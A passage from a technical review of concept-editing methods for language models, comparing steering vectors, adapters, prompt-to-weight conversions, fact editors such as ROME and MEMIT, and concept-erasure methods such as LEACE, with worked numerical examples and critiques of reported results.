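hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + (mₗ + v) = (hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ) + v

It matters to them because their steering depends on the input. At every layer they train a small adapter,

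h′ = h + BAh

where B and A are thin matrices like those of LoRA. (Some versions put a curve between the two.) An adapter can respond only to what it reads. Placed before the addition, it reads only the feed-forward output, which made up 40–70% of the size of the block's output in a small Llama model. Placed after, it also reads what attention and earlier layers contributed.

Reading a sum has a cost, since the adapter can't always separate the parts. Adila and colleagues work out how closely a linear edit that reads the whole stream can copy one that reads only the feed-forward output. The relative error of the best copy is

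Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of the edit's total squared size that lies along its i-th main pattern across the examples, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the patterns available in the whole stream. The error is small if both sets of vectors place the same examples close together.

### How close steering comes to fine-tuning

On six tests of reasoning and mathematics, the adapters' average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, even though Adila and colleagues trained about 0.04% as many parameters. They call this method activation steering, but in Xu and colleagues' terms it is a change to a matrix. When they instead trained one fixed vector per layer, which is steering in the usual sense, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, Qwen3-4B scored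 11.8 points lower with fixed vectors than with full fine-tuning.

The experiments don't establish that the location explains the adapters' success. ReFT, an older method, also edits the residual stream, but it trailed full fine-tuning by 2.8 to 10.9 points when applied at every layer with the same number of parameters. The new adapters drop constraints that ReFT puts on its matrices, and this may matter more than the location. The adapters also didn't always beat LoRA, although the abstract describes them as consistently better. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points, while the adapters trailed it by 0.9. All of these tests measure a skill with right answers. A fixed vector may be a worse substitute for fine-tuning in arithmetic than in making a text angrier, where a similar push at every token is closer to what the editor wants.

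### A target that neither edit reaches alone

Steering and fine-tuning also differ in ways that don't depend on the size of the edit. Adila and colleagues consider a block that outputs its input plus some features computed from that input. Fine-tuning the output weights can reweight the features but can't change the input term. Linear steering after the block multiplies the whole sum, so it can't treat the two terms differently.

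Take a block that computes x + ReLU(x), and suppose the target is 3x + ReLU(x). Two inputs are enough to show the conflict:

| | x = −1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block, x + ReLU(x) | −1 | 4 |
| Target, 3x + ReLU(x) | −3 | 8 |
| Reweight the feature, x + αReLU(x) | −1 for every α | 8 if α = 3 |
| Rescale the sum, β(x + ReLU(x)) | −3 if β = 3 | 8 if β = 2 |
| Both, β(x + αReLU(x)), with β = 3 and α = 1/3 | −3 | 8 |

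Reweighting fails at x = −1 because ReLU outputs zero there, which leaves nothing to reweight. Rescaling fails because it needs β = 3 for one input and β = 2 for the other. Adding a fixed vector fails because it would have to add −2 at one input and 4 at the other. Reweighting and rescaling could each fit these two inputs if they could also add a constant, but neither would then fit a third input such as x = −2.

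The conflict depends on which features the block has. If the block had another neuron that computes ReLU(−x), fine-tuning alone could reach the target, as x + 3ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(−x). Adila and colleagues state that fine-tuning fails to reach the target only if the features can't reproduce the input itself. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the proof doesn't show how often this limit matters in practice.

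Their experiments suggest that it matters a little. When they trained LoRA and an adapter together, the two at first learned much the same change, so they forced the two outputs to be perpendicular. Across three models and three tests, this combination had the best score in three of nine cases and tied for best in two others. Its largest win was by 0.6 points, while LoRA with a higher rank beat it by 5 points on one test.

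### A prompt as a weight change

Prompting, the strongest competitor in most of the benchmarks, changes neither weights nor activity directly. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that its effect on any one token is the same as that of a weight change.

Let a be the vector that the feed-forward layer receives for some token when there is no prompt, and a + δ the vector it receives with the prompt. The layer first multiplies this vector by a matrix F. To get the same result without the prompt, the model needs a changed matrix with

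(F + ΔF)a = F(a + δ)

The smallest change that achieves this (by the sum of its squared entries) is

ΔF = Fδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

This weight change is a rank-one matrix, like the change that ROME makes to edit a fact. If a block adds its output to a residual stream, the edit must also add δ as a constant term, because the stream lacks δ. This constant term is a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues applied both changes at every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The edited model's outputs without the prompt matched the original model's outputs with the prompt to about one part in a million.

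The exactness is not very remarkable, because the equation only constrains what ΔF does to a single vector, and some matrix can always map a given nonzero vector to any chosen vector. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, even before training, and for layers other than attention that take in context. Finding δ also requires running the model with the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that models process prompts through anything like a weight change.

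The patch is also specific to its token. Suppose F is the identity matrix, a = (3, 4) and the prompt adds δ = (0, 5). Then

ΔF = (0, 5)(3, 4)ᵀ / 25

which has rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Applied to (3, 4), it gives (0, 5), as it should. Applied to another token's vector, (4, −3), it gives zero, whatever the prompt would have done to that token.

### What survives averaging

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one patch that serves every token. For the constant term, they choose the vector δ that minimises the total squared distance to the tokens' own shifts:

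Σ‖δ − δᵢ‖²

The slope of this sum is zero where Σ(δ − δᵢ) = 0, so the best δ is the mean of the δᵢ. Each δᵢ is the activity on a token with the instruction minus the activity on the same token without it. The best single patch is therefore a mean of activity differences, which is how researchers already compute steering vectors. For the matrix, the same criterion gives an ordinary linear regression:

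ΔF = (Σ Fδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Mazzawi and colleagues conclude that this justifies averaging, which is true only in a limited sense. The mean is the constant vector closest to the instruction's effects at one point in the model, but a small average error there doesn't guarantee good text, and effects that differ between tokens can cancel. If an instruction shifts one token by (0, 4) and another by (0, −4), the mean is zero and adding it does nothing. The argument also doesn't cover the many steering vectors computed from different texts, such as angry and non-angry ones.

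They tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B, using ten or fewer examples for most tasks:

| Task | With the instruction | Patched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits, % correct | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite toxic sentences, % still toxic | 6.7 | 6.22 |
| Translate French words, similarity score | 97.37 | 92.74 |
| Match countries and capitals, % correct | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up 32 invented entries, % correct | 100 | 91 |

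The sentences started out 90.53% toxic, and the patch removed toxicity as well as the instruction did. The patch kept somewhat less of the sentences' meaning, scoring 62.16 for similarity to reference rewrites, compared with 68.09 for the instruction.

The patch lost about two fifths of the accuracy on capitals, which Mazzawi and colleagues still describe as highly comparable to prompting. One might guess that a fixed patch can carry an instruction such as "be polite", which asks for a similar change everywhere, but not one whose answer depends on the input. Multiplication doesn't fit that explanation, because its answers depend on the input too and the patch got them all right. (The arithmetic scores are the best over ten training steps, and each test had only 20 problems.)

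With 32 invented entries, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% when the test questions used new wording, a weakness also seen in fact editing. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

Gemma's feed-forward layers also have no constant term to hold δ, so for the invented entries Mazzawi and colleagues fitted a change to the output matrix that comes as close as possible to adding the vector on the sampled tokens. This is the method from the toy network, where p·n happened to equal 1, and it can fail in the same way on tokens outside the sample.

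### Turning weight edits into vectors

*Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. It is a direction in weight space, whereas a steering vector is a direction in activation space. Adding a task vector to a model's weights improves performance on that task. Researchers can also negate task vectors, or add several together to combine edits.

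Steering vectors are harder to combine. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, therefore train a LoRA adapter for each behaviour and convert the adapters into vectors. Let h(x, s) be the residual stream on input x when the adapter has strength s, with s = 0 meaning no adapter and s = 1 the full adapter. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s ∂h/∂s

with the slope ∂h/∂s taken at s = 0. The slope is a direction in the residual stream, but it varies with x. To get a fixed vector, Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. As with the prompt patches, the mean is the constant with the smallest squared error.

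The conversion has two sources of error, and they bound each of them. One is curvature. With a single adapter, the error from treating the effect as a straight line is at most

½s² Σᵢ max|∂²hᵢ/∂s²|

where the sum runs over the entries of the stream and the maximum over strengths between 0 and s. For example, let two successive layers each multiply a number by 1, and let the edit add s to both multipliers. An input of 1 then becomes (1 + s)² = 1 + 2s + s², while the straight line gives 1 + 2s. At s = 0.1 the two values are 1.21 and 1.2. At s = 1, the full edit, they are 4 and 3. The error is s², which is exactly the bound.

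The other error comes from averaging over inputs, and it remains even without curvature. The rank-one weight change in the toy network added (0, 2) on one input and (0, 0.5) on the other. The effect at that layer is exactly proportional to the strength, so it has no curvature, but the average, (0, 1.25), is still off by 0.75 on both inputs. Kunda and colleagues show that the mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q is the largest rate at which the slope changes from input to input.

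Both bounds depend on second derivatives, so the researchers developed a way to merge adapters that keeps these derivatives small. They tested the resulting vectors on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training answers for each style. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that a trained classifier judged to have the requested style, alone and in combination with the others.

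| Model | Best other steering method | Converted vectors, one layer | Converted vectors, all layers | Merged weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

The vectors at one layer averaged 46.4% across the models, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. Almost all of that lead comes from Qwen. On Gemma it is 0.7 points, well within the uncertainty.

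The weight edits produced the target style in 79.9% of answers on average. They act at every layer, so the fairest comparison is with vectors added at every layer, which kept most of the effect on Qwen but only about half of it on the other two models. On Gemma, the merged weights produced analogies in 61.5% of answers, while the vectors produced them in 0.3%. A fixed vector may be a poor substitute for a weight edit in this case because elaborate analogies depend on the question. The classifiers check only for the style, so an answer can pass without being correct or coherent.

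### Turning vectors into weight edits

*Steer2Edit*, the method of Sun and colleagues for turning a steering vector v into rank-one weight changes, works in the opposite direction. They derive each part of the change to a component (a neuron or an attention head) from a separate requirement. The edit should move the component's output only along v, so the output direction has to be v. It should act most on inputs where the component already pushes along v, and the input direction Wᵀv gives the highest correlation with that existing push. The size depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

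λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / c

Here t is the alignment threshold and c controls the overall strength.

In the toy network with v = (0, 1), the three neurons have g = 0, 1 and 0.71. With t = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the method adds 0, 1.4 and 0.81 times v to their columns. This injects (0, 1.48) when the activities are (2, 1, 0.1) and (0, 3.61) when they are (0.5, 2, 1). The original vector would add the same amount both times. The conversion keeps the vector's direction, but the amount it adds depends on the input, so the two edits are not equivalent.

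An exact translation would also have brought no improvement, since it would reproduce the vector's results. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, their weight edits beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The exception was a vector added at a single layer of Mistral-7B, which did about as well on refusals. The comparison somewhat favours the weight edits, because Sun and colleagues searched over three settings for them, including separate budgets for neurons and attention heads.

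The edits that worked best for refusals and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those that worked best for shorter reasoning changed neurons across many layers. Adding a vector at one layer doesn't allow this choice of which components to change.

### Small edits and practical ones

Adding a steering vector of any length is exactly equivalent to changing a constant term, and Dherin and colleagues' patch exactly reproduces a prompt's effect on its token, however large that effect is. The steering vector equivalence also holds for edits at several layers, as long as each vector is added to the constant term at its own layer.

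The approximations are more fragile. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link between steering and fine-tuning may break down for large changes. They find it somewhat reassuring that adding a nonlinearity to their adapters barely improved accuracy, but a linear adapter can still change the residual stream a great deal. Their expansion also describes only one layer. If an edit changes several layers, each later layer receives a different input from the one the formula assumes, and the products of changes, which a first-order analysis ignores, begin to accumulate.

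Edits are often much larger than these approximations assume. Kunda and colleagues measure slopes at s = 0 but want the behaviour of the full adapter at s = 1. *AxBench* tunes the strength for the best answers, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, and neither requires the change to be small. At large strengths, a first-order equivalence can't show that a vector and a weight edit will produce the same text.

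## Which edit removes or replaces a concept with the least disturbance?

A theory can rank edits even when they are not equivalent, if someone specifies what the edit must achieve and what counts as damage. The standard mathematical problem is then to find, among all the edits that achieve the change, the one that alters everything else least. Researchers have solved versions of this problem for correcting a fact, removing a concept and replacing one concept with another, and the solutions share a formula.

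### Two fact editors with one objective

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that ROME and MEMIT both aim to store new facts while preserving the layer's output on everything else. ROME inserts one fact at a time, while MEMIT inserts thousands at once.

Let n₁, n₂, … be the neuron activities on ordinary text, n* the activities on the fact to change, and m* the layer output that would lead the model to the new answer. Changing the output matrix W by ΔW shifts the output on ordinary text by ΔW nᵢ. ROME solves

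minimise Σ‖ΔW nᵢ‖² subject to (W + ΔW)n* = m*

The solution is a rank-one change, ΔW = upᵀ, with

u = m* − Wn*

p = S⁻¹n* / (n*ᵀS⁻¹n*)

where S is the sum of the matrices nᵢnᵢᵀ. The vector u is what the output lacks, and p determines which inputs trigger the change.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and S = diag(4, 1), so the first is much more active on ordinary text. If the fact activates both equally, n* = (1, 1), then p = (0.2, 0.8). The edit relies mainly on the second neuron because that neuron is less active on ordinary text. Setting p = (0.5, 0.5) would also insert the fact, but the sum of (p·nᵢ)² over ordinary text would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

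MEMIT drops the requirement that the new output be exact, and trades the two aims against each other:

minimise λΣ‖ΔW nᵢ‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)n* − m*‖²

For a single fact, MEMIT's edit is ROME's ΔW multiplied by q/(q + λ), where q = n*ᵀS⁻¹n*, so it has the same direction and is slightly smaller. MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, but this separate step works with either objective. When Gupta and colleagues omitted it and inserted 1,000 facts one at a time, ROME and MEMIT had overall scores of 89.57 and 89.51 on GPT2-XL, 92.34 each on GPT-J, and 91.69 and 90.86 on Llama-2-7B.

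Gupta and colleagues also derive EMMET, a version of ROME that inserts many facts at once. EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically on batches of up to 10,000 facts, and both lowered scores on four unrelated language tasks by similar amounts. The researchers had expected EMMET's exact constraint to do less damage to the model's other abilities. They conclude that exactness doesn't help, perhaps because n* is only an average over several contexts.

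However, their experiment can't really test this. EMMET must invert a matrix that is often numerically unstable, so the researchers add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. This addition makes EMMET's formula algebraically the same as MEMIT's at a particular value of λ, so the experiment compares one method with itself at different settings. This would also explain why both reached the same peak performance, but at different weights on preservation.

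### When is a concept erased?

When we remove a concept, we have no desired output m* to aim for, so we need another constraint. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses guardedness. Let x be the model's activity on a text, and let the label z be 1 if the text expresses anger and 0 if it doesn't. The activity linearly guards the label if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor b + w·x has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

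They prove that this holds exactly when every entry of x has zero covariance with z. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance is the difference in means multiplied by a positive constant (a quarter, if half the texts are angry). The concept is therefore linearly guarded exactly when its difference-in-means steering vector is zero.

A linear predictor's average score on angry texts equals its score at the average angry text. If angry and other texts have the same average, the predictor's average score is therefore the same for both. Under a convex loss, varying the score around its average never lowers the average loss, so giving every text that average score would do at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly along the difference lowers its loss.

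### The smallest edit that erases

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) considers every affine edit, Ax + b, and solves

minimise the average of ‖Ax + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Ax + b, z) = 0

If c is the covariance between x and z, then Cov(Ax + b, z) = Ac. The constraint therefore says only that A must send c to zero. For a single yes-or-no concept, the solution is

x′ = x − c(p·(x − μ)), with p = S⁻¹c / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

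where μ is the average activity and S is now the covariance matrix of x. The formula for p is the same as ROME's, with c in place of n*. ROME must change the output on n* by u, and LEACE must change c by −c. Both have to do so while affecting ordinary activity as little as possible.

Plain projection, which subtracts the component of x − μ along c, also sends c to zero. It uses p = c/(cᵀc), which does not depend on how the activity varies. For example, with S = diag(4, 1), zero mean and c along (1, 1), plain projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from both entries, while LEACE subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. The table shows what each does to an input one standard deviation from the mean along each axis.

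| Input | After plain projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1.6, −0.4) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.2) |
| Mean squared disturbance | 2(0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 2.5 | 2(0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1) = 1.6 |

LEACE disturbs the first input much less and the second one more, which pays off because the activity varies more along the first axis.

The general formula reaches this result by whitening, or rescaling the activity so that it varies equally in every direction. Here, whitening halves the first entry, so (2, 0) becomes (1, 0) and c points along (0.5, 1). In the whitened space, plain projection is the best edit, and it takes (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). Doubling the first entry then reverses the whitening and gives (1.6, −0.4).

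An orthogonal projection moves every point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, but it isn't optimal because the constraint doesn't require the points to land there. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the second entry of x equals the first entry plus the label (coded as 1 or −1). Plain projection sets the second entry to zero. LEACE replaces it with the first entry, which removes only the label and halves the mean squared disturbance from 2 to 1.

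"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests whether a smaller disturbance also means less damage to a language model by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven models. In LLaMA-7B, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that uses orthogonal projection. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.90. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, but SAL also lacks the constant term b, which may account for some of the difference.

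The whitened projection can lengthen a vector, which is a practical drawback. In the two-entry example, LEACE takes (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), which raises the squared length from 2 to 2.72. At certain layers of some models, repeated lengthening made the activity grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE increased the total variance, and any such mixture still erases the concept.

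### Replacing one concept with another

With zero mean and unit covariance, S is the identity matrix and LEACE reduces to plain projection, which is how Gaintseva and colleagues prove projection optimal in that case. They then change the constraint to cover replacement. Suppose the activity's covariance is c₁ with a source concept and c₂ with a target concept. They require the edited activity to have the covariance with the source label that the original had with the target label:

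Cov(Ax + b, z₁) = c₂

The smallest affine edit that achieves this is

x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁)(p·(x − μ)), with p = S⁻¹c₁ / (c₁ᵀS⁻¹c₁)

This is the ROME formula with u = c₂ − c₁. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting c₂ = −c₁ subtracts twice as much, which for standardised activity is a reflection. A reflection swaps a concept with its opposite, so an edit meant to turn toxic text into polite text would also turn polite text toxic. Using a reflection also means assuming that every text has either the concept or its opposite.

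Gaintseva and colleagues present their general solution, MidSteer, as a one-way replacement. They used MidSteer and two kinds of reflection, with and without whitening, to replace "horse" with "motorcycle" in an image generator. All three edits turned horses into motorcycles. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the images' similarity to "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with both kinds of reflection but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

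The theorem does not guarantee this, though, because its constraint involves only the source label. The edit leaves activity along c₂ alone only if p·c₂ = 0. With S = diag(4, 1) and c₁ = (1, 1), a target of c₂ = (4, −1) meets this condition. If the target is instead (1, −1), the condition fails and the edit moves activity at (1, −1) to (1, 0.2). Horses and motorcycles apparently come close enough to meeting the condition, but concepts that are nearly opposites would not.

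The team also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. The "plain" edit in this table subtracts a multiple of the activity's component along the steering vector. The last column is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well Llama's text still expresses four unrelated concepts, such as sarcasm and mathematics, when Llama is asked for them.

| Edit and strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
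|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Plain, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| Reflection with whitening, 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| Reflection with whitening, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter and preserved the unrelated concepts. The plain edit did almost nothing at a strength of 3 and ruined the text at 5. Whitening seems to have prevented this damage, since both whitened edits avoided it, and aiming at a separate target seems to have made the edit more effective. But helpfulness did not rise, so the experiment shows that toxicity was suppressed but not replaced.

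The theory also doesn't show how strong an edit should be. A strength of 1 gives the replacement that the constraint describes. At a strength of 5, the covariance with the source label becomes 5c₂ − 4c₁. The edit is still the smallest that produces this covariance, but only testing can show whether that covariance is a good target.

### Why the theorems don't cover ordinary steering

Ordinary steering adds the same vector sv to every input, and

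Cov(x + sv, z) = Cov(x, z)

A steering vector shifts the activations for angry texts and other texts by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. No steering vector, however long, can satisfy the constraints in LEACE or MidSteer unless the activations already satisfied them. The theorems therefore rank projections, reflections and other affine edits, but not the most common kind of steering.

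Addition can again be the smallest edit when it is applied only to some inputs. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) considers edits that change only the texts with the unwanted concept and must make their average representation equal to that of the other texts. The smallest such edit, measured by mean squared distance, adds the difference between the two averages to each text's representation. The average movement must equal that difference, and any variation around it would increase the mean squared distance, so every text should move by the same amount.

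This requires knowing which texts have the concept, but that knowledge can make the edit much smaller. In the example with S = diag(4, 1), suppose half the texts are angry and their average differs from that of the others by (0.8, 0.8). Moving only the angry texts gives a mean squared disturbance of 0.64, compared with 1.6 for LEACE, which treats all texts alike. Belrose and colleagues show that if the labels are available, the smallest edit of all moves both groups to their common average, which here reduces the disturbance to 0.32. These figures assume perfect labels, but in practice a detector has to supply them. During text generation, Singh and colleagues treat the model's activity as toxic if it is closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one.

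EleutherAI, a research group that worked on LEACE, defends the difference in means with a different argument in a blog post. This argument covers adding the difference to every input. It assumes that the model computes the concept from its activity with a linear function, β·x + α, that the researcher doesn't know. The only other assumption is that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would, so the labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.

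Let δ be the difference in means. The post proves that any such function has β·δ > 0, so adding δ always pushes it the right way. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 belongs to a function that beats a constant, after suitable scaling and shifting. The researcher therefore knows nothing about the part of β perpendicular to δ. If the steering direction has a part perpendicular to δ, adding it will push the function the wrong way for some possible β, so δ is the direction with the best worst case.

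For example, let δ = (1, 1) and S = diag(4, 1). A linear probe fitted by least squares to detect the concept points along S⁻¹δ = (0.25, 1). If the model's function has β = (5, −2), adding δ raises the function's output by 3, but adding the probe's direction lowers it by 0.75. This may help explain why linear probes in *AxBench* detected concepts well but steered poorly.

However, the guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size. A function with β = (5, −4.9), for example, would rise by only 0.1. If the researcher knew β, the most efficient direction would be β itself. Training a vector on the model's output gives some information about β, so trained vectors can beat the difference in means by a wide margin without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes a linear function, which is a strong assumption when many nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the output.

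### What linear erasure leaves behind

A concept can still be detected in the activity when its covariance with the activity is zero. Suppose, after an edit, some entry of x is always 0 on ordinary texts, while on angry texts it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. The average is 0 for both kinds of text, so LEACE would change nothing. Yet checking whether the value is 0 identifies every angry text.

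Even a linear score can help tell angry texts from ordinary ones here, because an ordinary text scores higher than an angry one 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that guardedness limits how far a predictor can reduce its expected loss, not how well it can rank pairs of texts. Tests of concept detection, including the one in *AxBench*, often measure ranking.

Singh and colleagues remove some of what remains by matching the covariance of the activity as well as the average. When the activity has a single entry, the edit shifts the values for texts that have the concept to the other texts' average and scales their spread to match. The general formula turns one normal distribution into another with the least movement, and it is also the smallest affine edit that matches both quantities for any distributions.

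The test used short biographies. A classifier was trained to predict each person's profession from a language model's activations. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Averages matched | Averages and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
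| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

LEACE and the plain shift both make the averages equal, and they reduced the gap by almost the same amount. So the choice of constraint mattered more here than meeting it with the smallest possible change. Both left much of the gap in BERT and Llama-2-7B, partly because averages that are equal over all biographies can still differ among, say, surgeons. Matching covariances reduced the gap more on every model, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

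Matching averages reduced the share of GPT-2's completions that were toxic from 25% to 16%, and matching covariances as well reduced it to 9%. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. DExperts, an earlier method that needs extra training, reached 2% toxicity at a perplexity of 27.2. The smallest edit of its kind therefore removed less toxicity than DExperts and raised perplexity more.

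### What squared distance misses

Belrose and colleagues partly answer the objection that distance between activity vectors isn't what matters to a user. LEACE changes each entry of the activity vector as little as the constraint allows, so it remains optimal even if some entries matter more than others. It would also remain the best affine eraser if we weighted directions by their influence on the model's output, as long as the weights were the same for every input and the edits were small enough for the weights to describe their effect.

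Real models satisfy neither condition exactly. The same movement can change the output a lot on one input and not at all on another. In the two-entry example, LEACE disturbs the input (0, 1) more than plain projection does. If the later layers are sensitive to inputs like that one, plain projection could change the output less, even though its average disturbance is larger.

An edit can also aim to preserve something more specific than the whole activity vector. SPLINCE, a method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, erases a concept while keeping the activity's covariance with the label of a chosen task. An editor who cares about one task might accept a larger squared distance from the original activity to keep that covariance.

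### Staying close to natural activity

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) replace squared distance with a different criterion for minimal damage. They assume that a model's activations on real text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and that edits along this surface preserve other concepts better than edits that leave it.

The method trains a small neural network to detect the concept, then finds the direction to move each activity vector to change the network's prediction. It keeps only the part of that movement that lies along directions in which the vector's nearest neighbours among unedited vectors vary. It limits each step to a fixed fraction of the average distance to those neighbours, and repeats the process, retraining the detector every eight rounds.

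MANCE was tested on 13 language models and three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), for a total of 39 combinations. After LEACE alone, a newly trained nonlinear detector still beat guessing the most common label by about 19 percentage points. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced this margin to 1.5 points, while accuracy on a concept meant to be kept, such as profession, fell by at most one point. This held in 38 of the 39 combinations. Adding a step beforehand to remove the largest difference in covariance left almost no margin when accuracy on the kept concept was allowed to fall by three points.

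Avitan and colleagues credit the surface constraint, because a version without it left 6 to 10 points. But that version also replaced the individual limit on each step with one global step size, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The method also has no theorem behind it. A different detector might still find the concept, and the damage to unmeasured concepts is unknown. All these tests apply detectors to the model's activity and don't examine the text that an edited model writes.

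Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, start from the assumption that a concept occupies many directions instead of one. A conceptor is the matrix C that solves

minimise the average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

over texts about the concept, from both of its poles (positive and negative sentiment, for example). The solution is C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the average of xxᵀ. A direction whose average squared activity is r keeps the fraction r/(r + α⁻²) of its size. With α = 1 and R = diag(4, 1), the conceptor multiplies the first entry by 0.8 and the second by 0.5. Steering means replacing the activity with a multiple of Cx, or mixing the two.

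Fitting a conceptor is also a least-disturbance problem, but it minimises disturbance only to texts about the concept. The objective doesn't protect other texts, and it doesn't separate the concept from whatever else the texts about it contain. With α = 10, the sentiment conceptor for Gemma-2-2B kept the equivalent of 196.4 directions on average, when its 200 training sentences could span at most 200.

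Steering with conceptors raised the sentiment score above the unedited model's on 68% of 500 new prompts, compared with 56% for each of two additive methods. On political leaning and depression, conceptors led by only 2 to 9 points across two models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues emphasise that conceptors also produced degenerate text in fewer configurations, 13% against 58% for adding the mean activity. But the 13% is for mixing; replacing the activity outright, which steered more strongly, gave degenerate text in 38% of configurations, more than the 30% for their version of difference in means. That version subtracts the average of random sentences from the average over both poles, so unlike an ordinary steering vector, it doesn't point from negative to positive.

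A conceptor can't achieve every effect that additive steering can, although the researchers also argue that it can, because its directions include nearly all of the difference in means. A conceptor only rescales activity that is already there, so if it takes x to Cx, it takes −x to −Cx. Adding a vector moves both x and −x the same way, so it can push a text towards one pole even when the text's activity starts at zero or on the other side.

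## How can an edit be judged by the text the model then writes?

Squared distance and similar measures describe activity inside the model, but users only see its text. Researchers who study controlled generation start from the text. They want a language model to write fluently while giving every text a required attribute, such as a topic, sentiment or reading level. Concept editing is one way to do this, and a standard based on text can apply to prompts, vectors and weight changes.

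### From control codes to token scores

In the original training of CTRL, a 2019 model, each text began with a code for its domain or style, so that a user could later request a style by starting the prompt with its code.

*Plug and Play Language Models*, also from 2019, introduced PPLM, which avoided retraining and was already a form of concept editing. PPLM uses a small classifier to estimate whether the text so far has the desired attribute. At each token, it shifts the model's hidden activity in the direction that raises that estimate fastest. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) describes a second adjustment in each step, which keeps the text likely under the unmodified model. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, note that PPLM's developers also had to rerank finished texts and stop the updates early to avoid degenerate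 output.

Later methods change the model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) rather than its activity. GeDi reweights the logits with a second language model trained on labelled classes of text. FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. DExperts adds to the original logits the difference between an "expert" model's logits and an "anti-expert" model's.

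In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) replace these trained helpers with word counts. They score each token by how much more common it is in texts with the attribute than in other texts, and divide by the standard error so that rare tokens don't dominate. During generation, they take the model's most likely candidates and add a constant δ to the logits of the highest-scoring ones. If only one token is favoured, this multiplies its odds by e^δ. With δ = 1.5, the best value in their reading-level test, a token with a 10% probability would rise to 33%.

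When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote texts for three reading levels, a judge model recognised the intended level 84.5% of the time with this method and 37.1% with prompting. But Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was a weak baseline. On toxicity, the method had slightly higher accuracy than DExperts but a lower F1 score (0.552 against 0.585), which penalises both missed cases and false positives.

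### What would a perfect edit produce?

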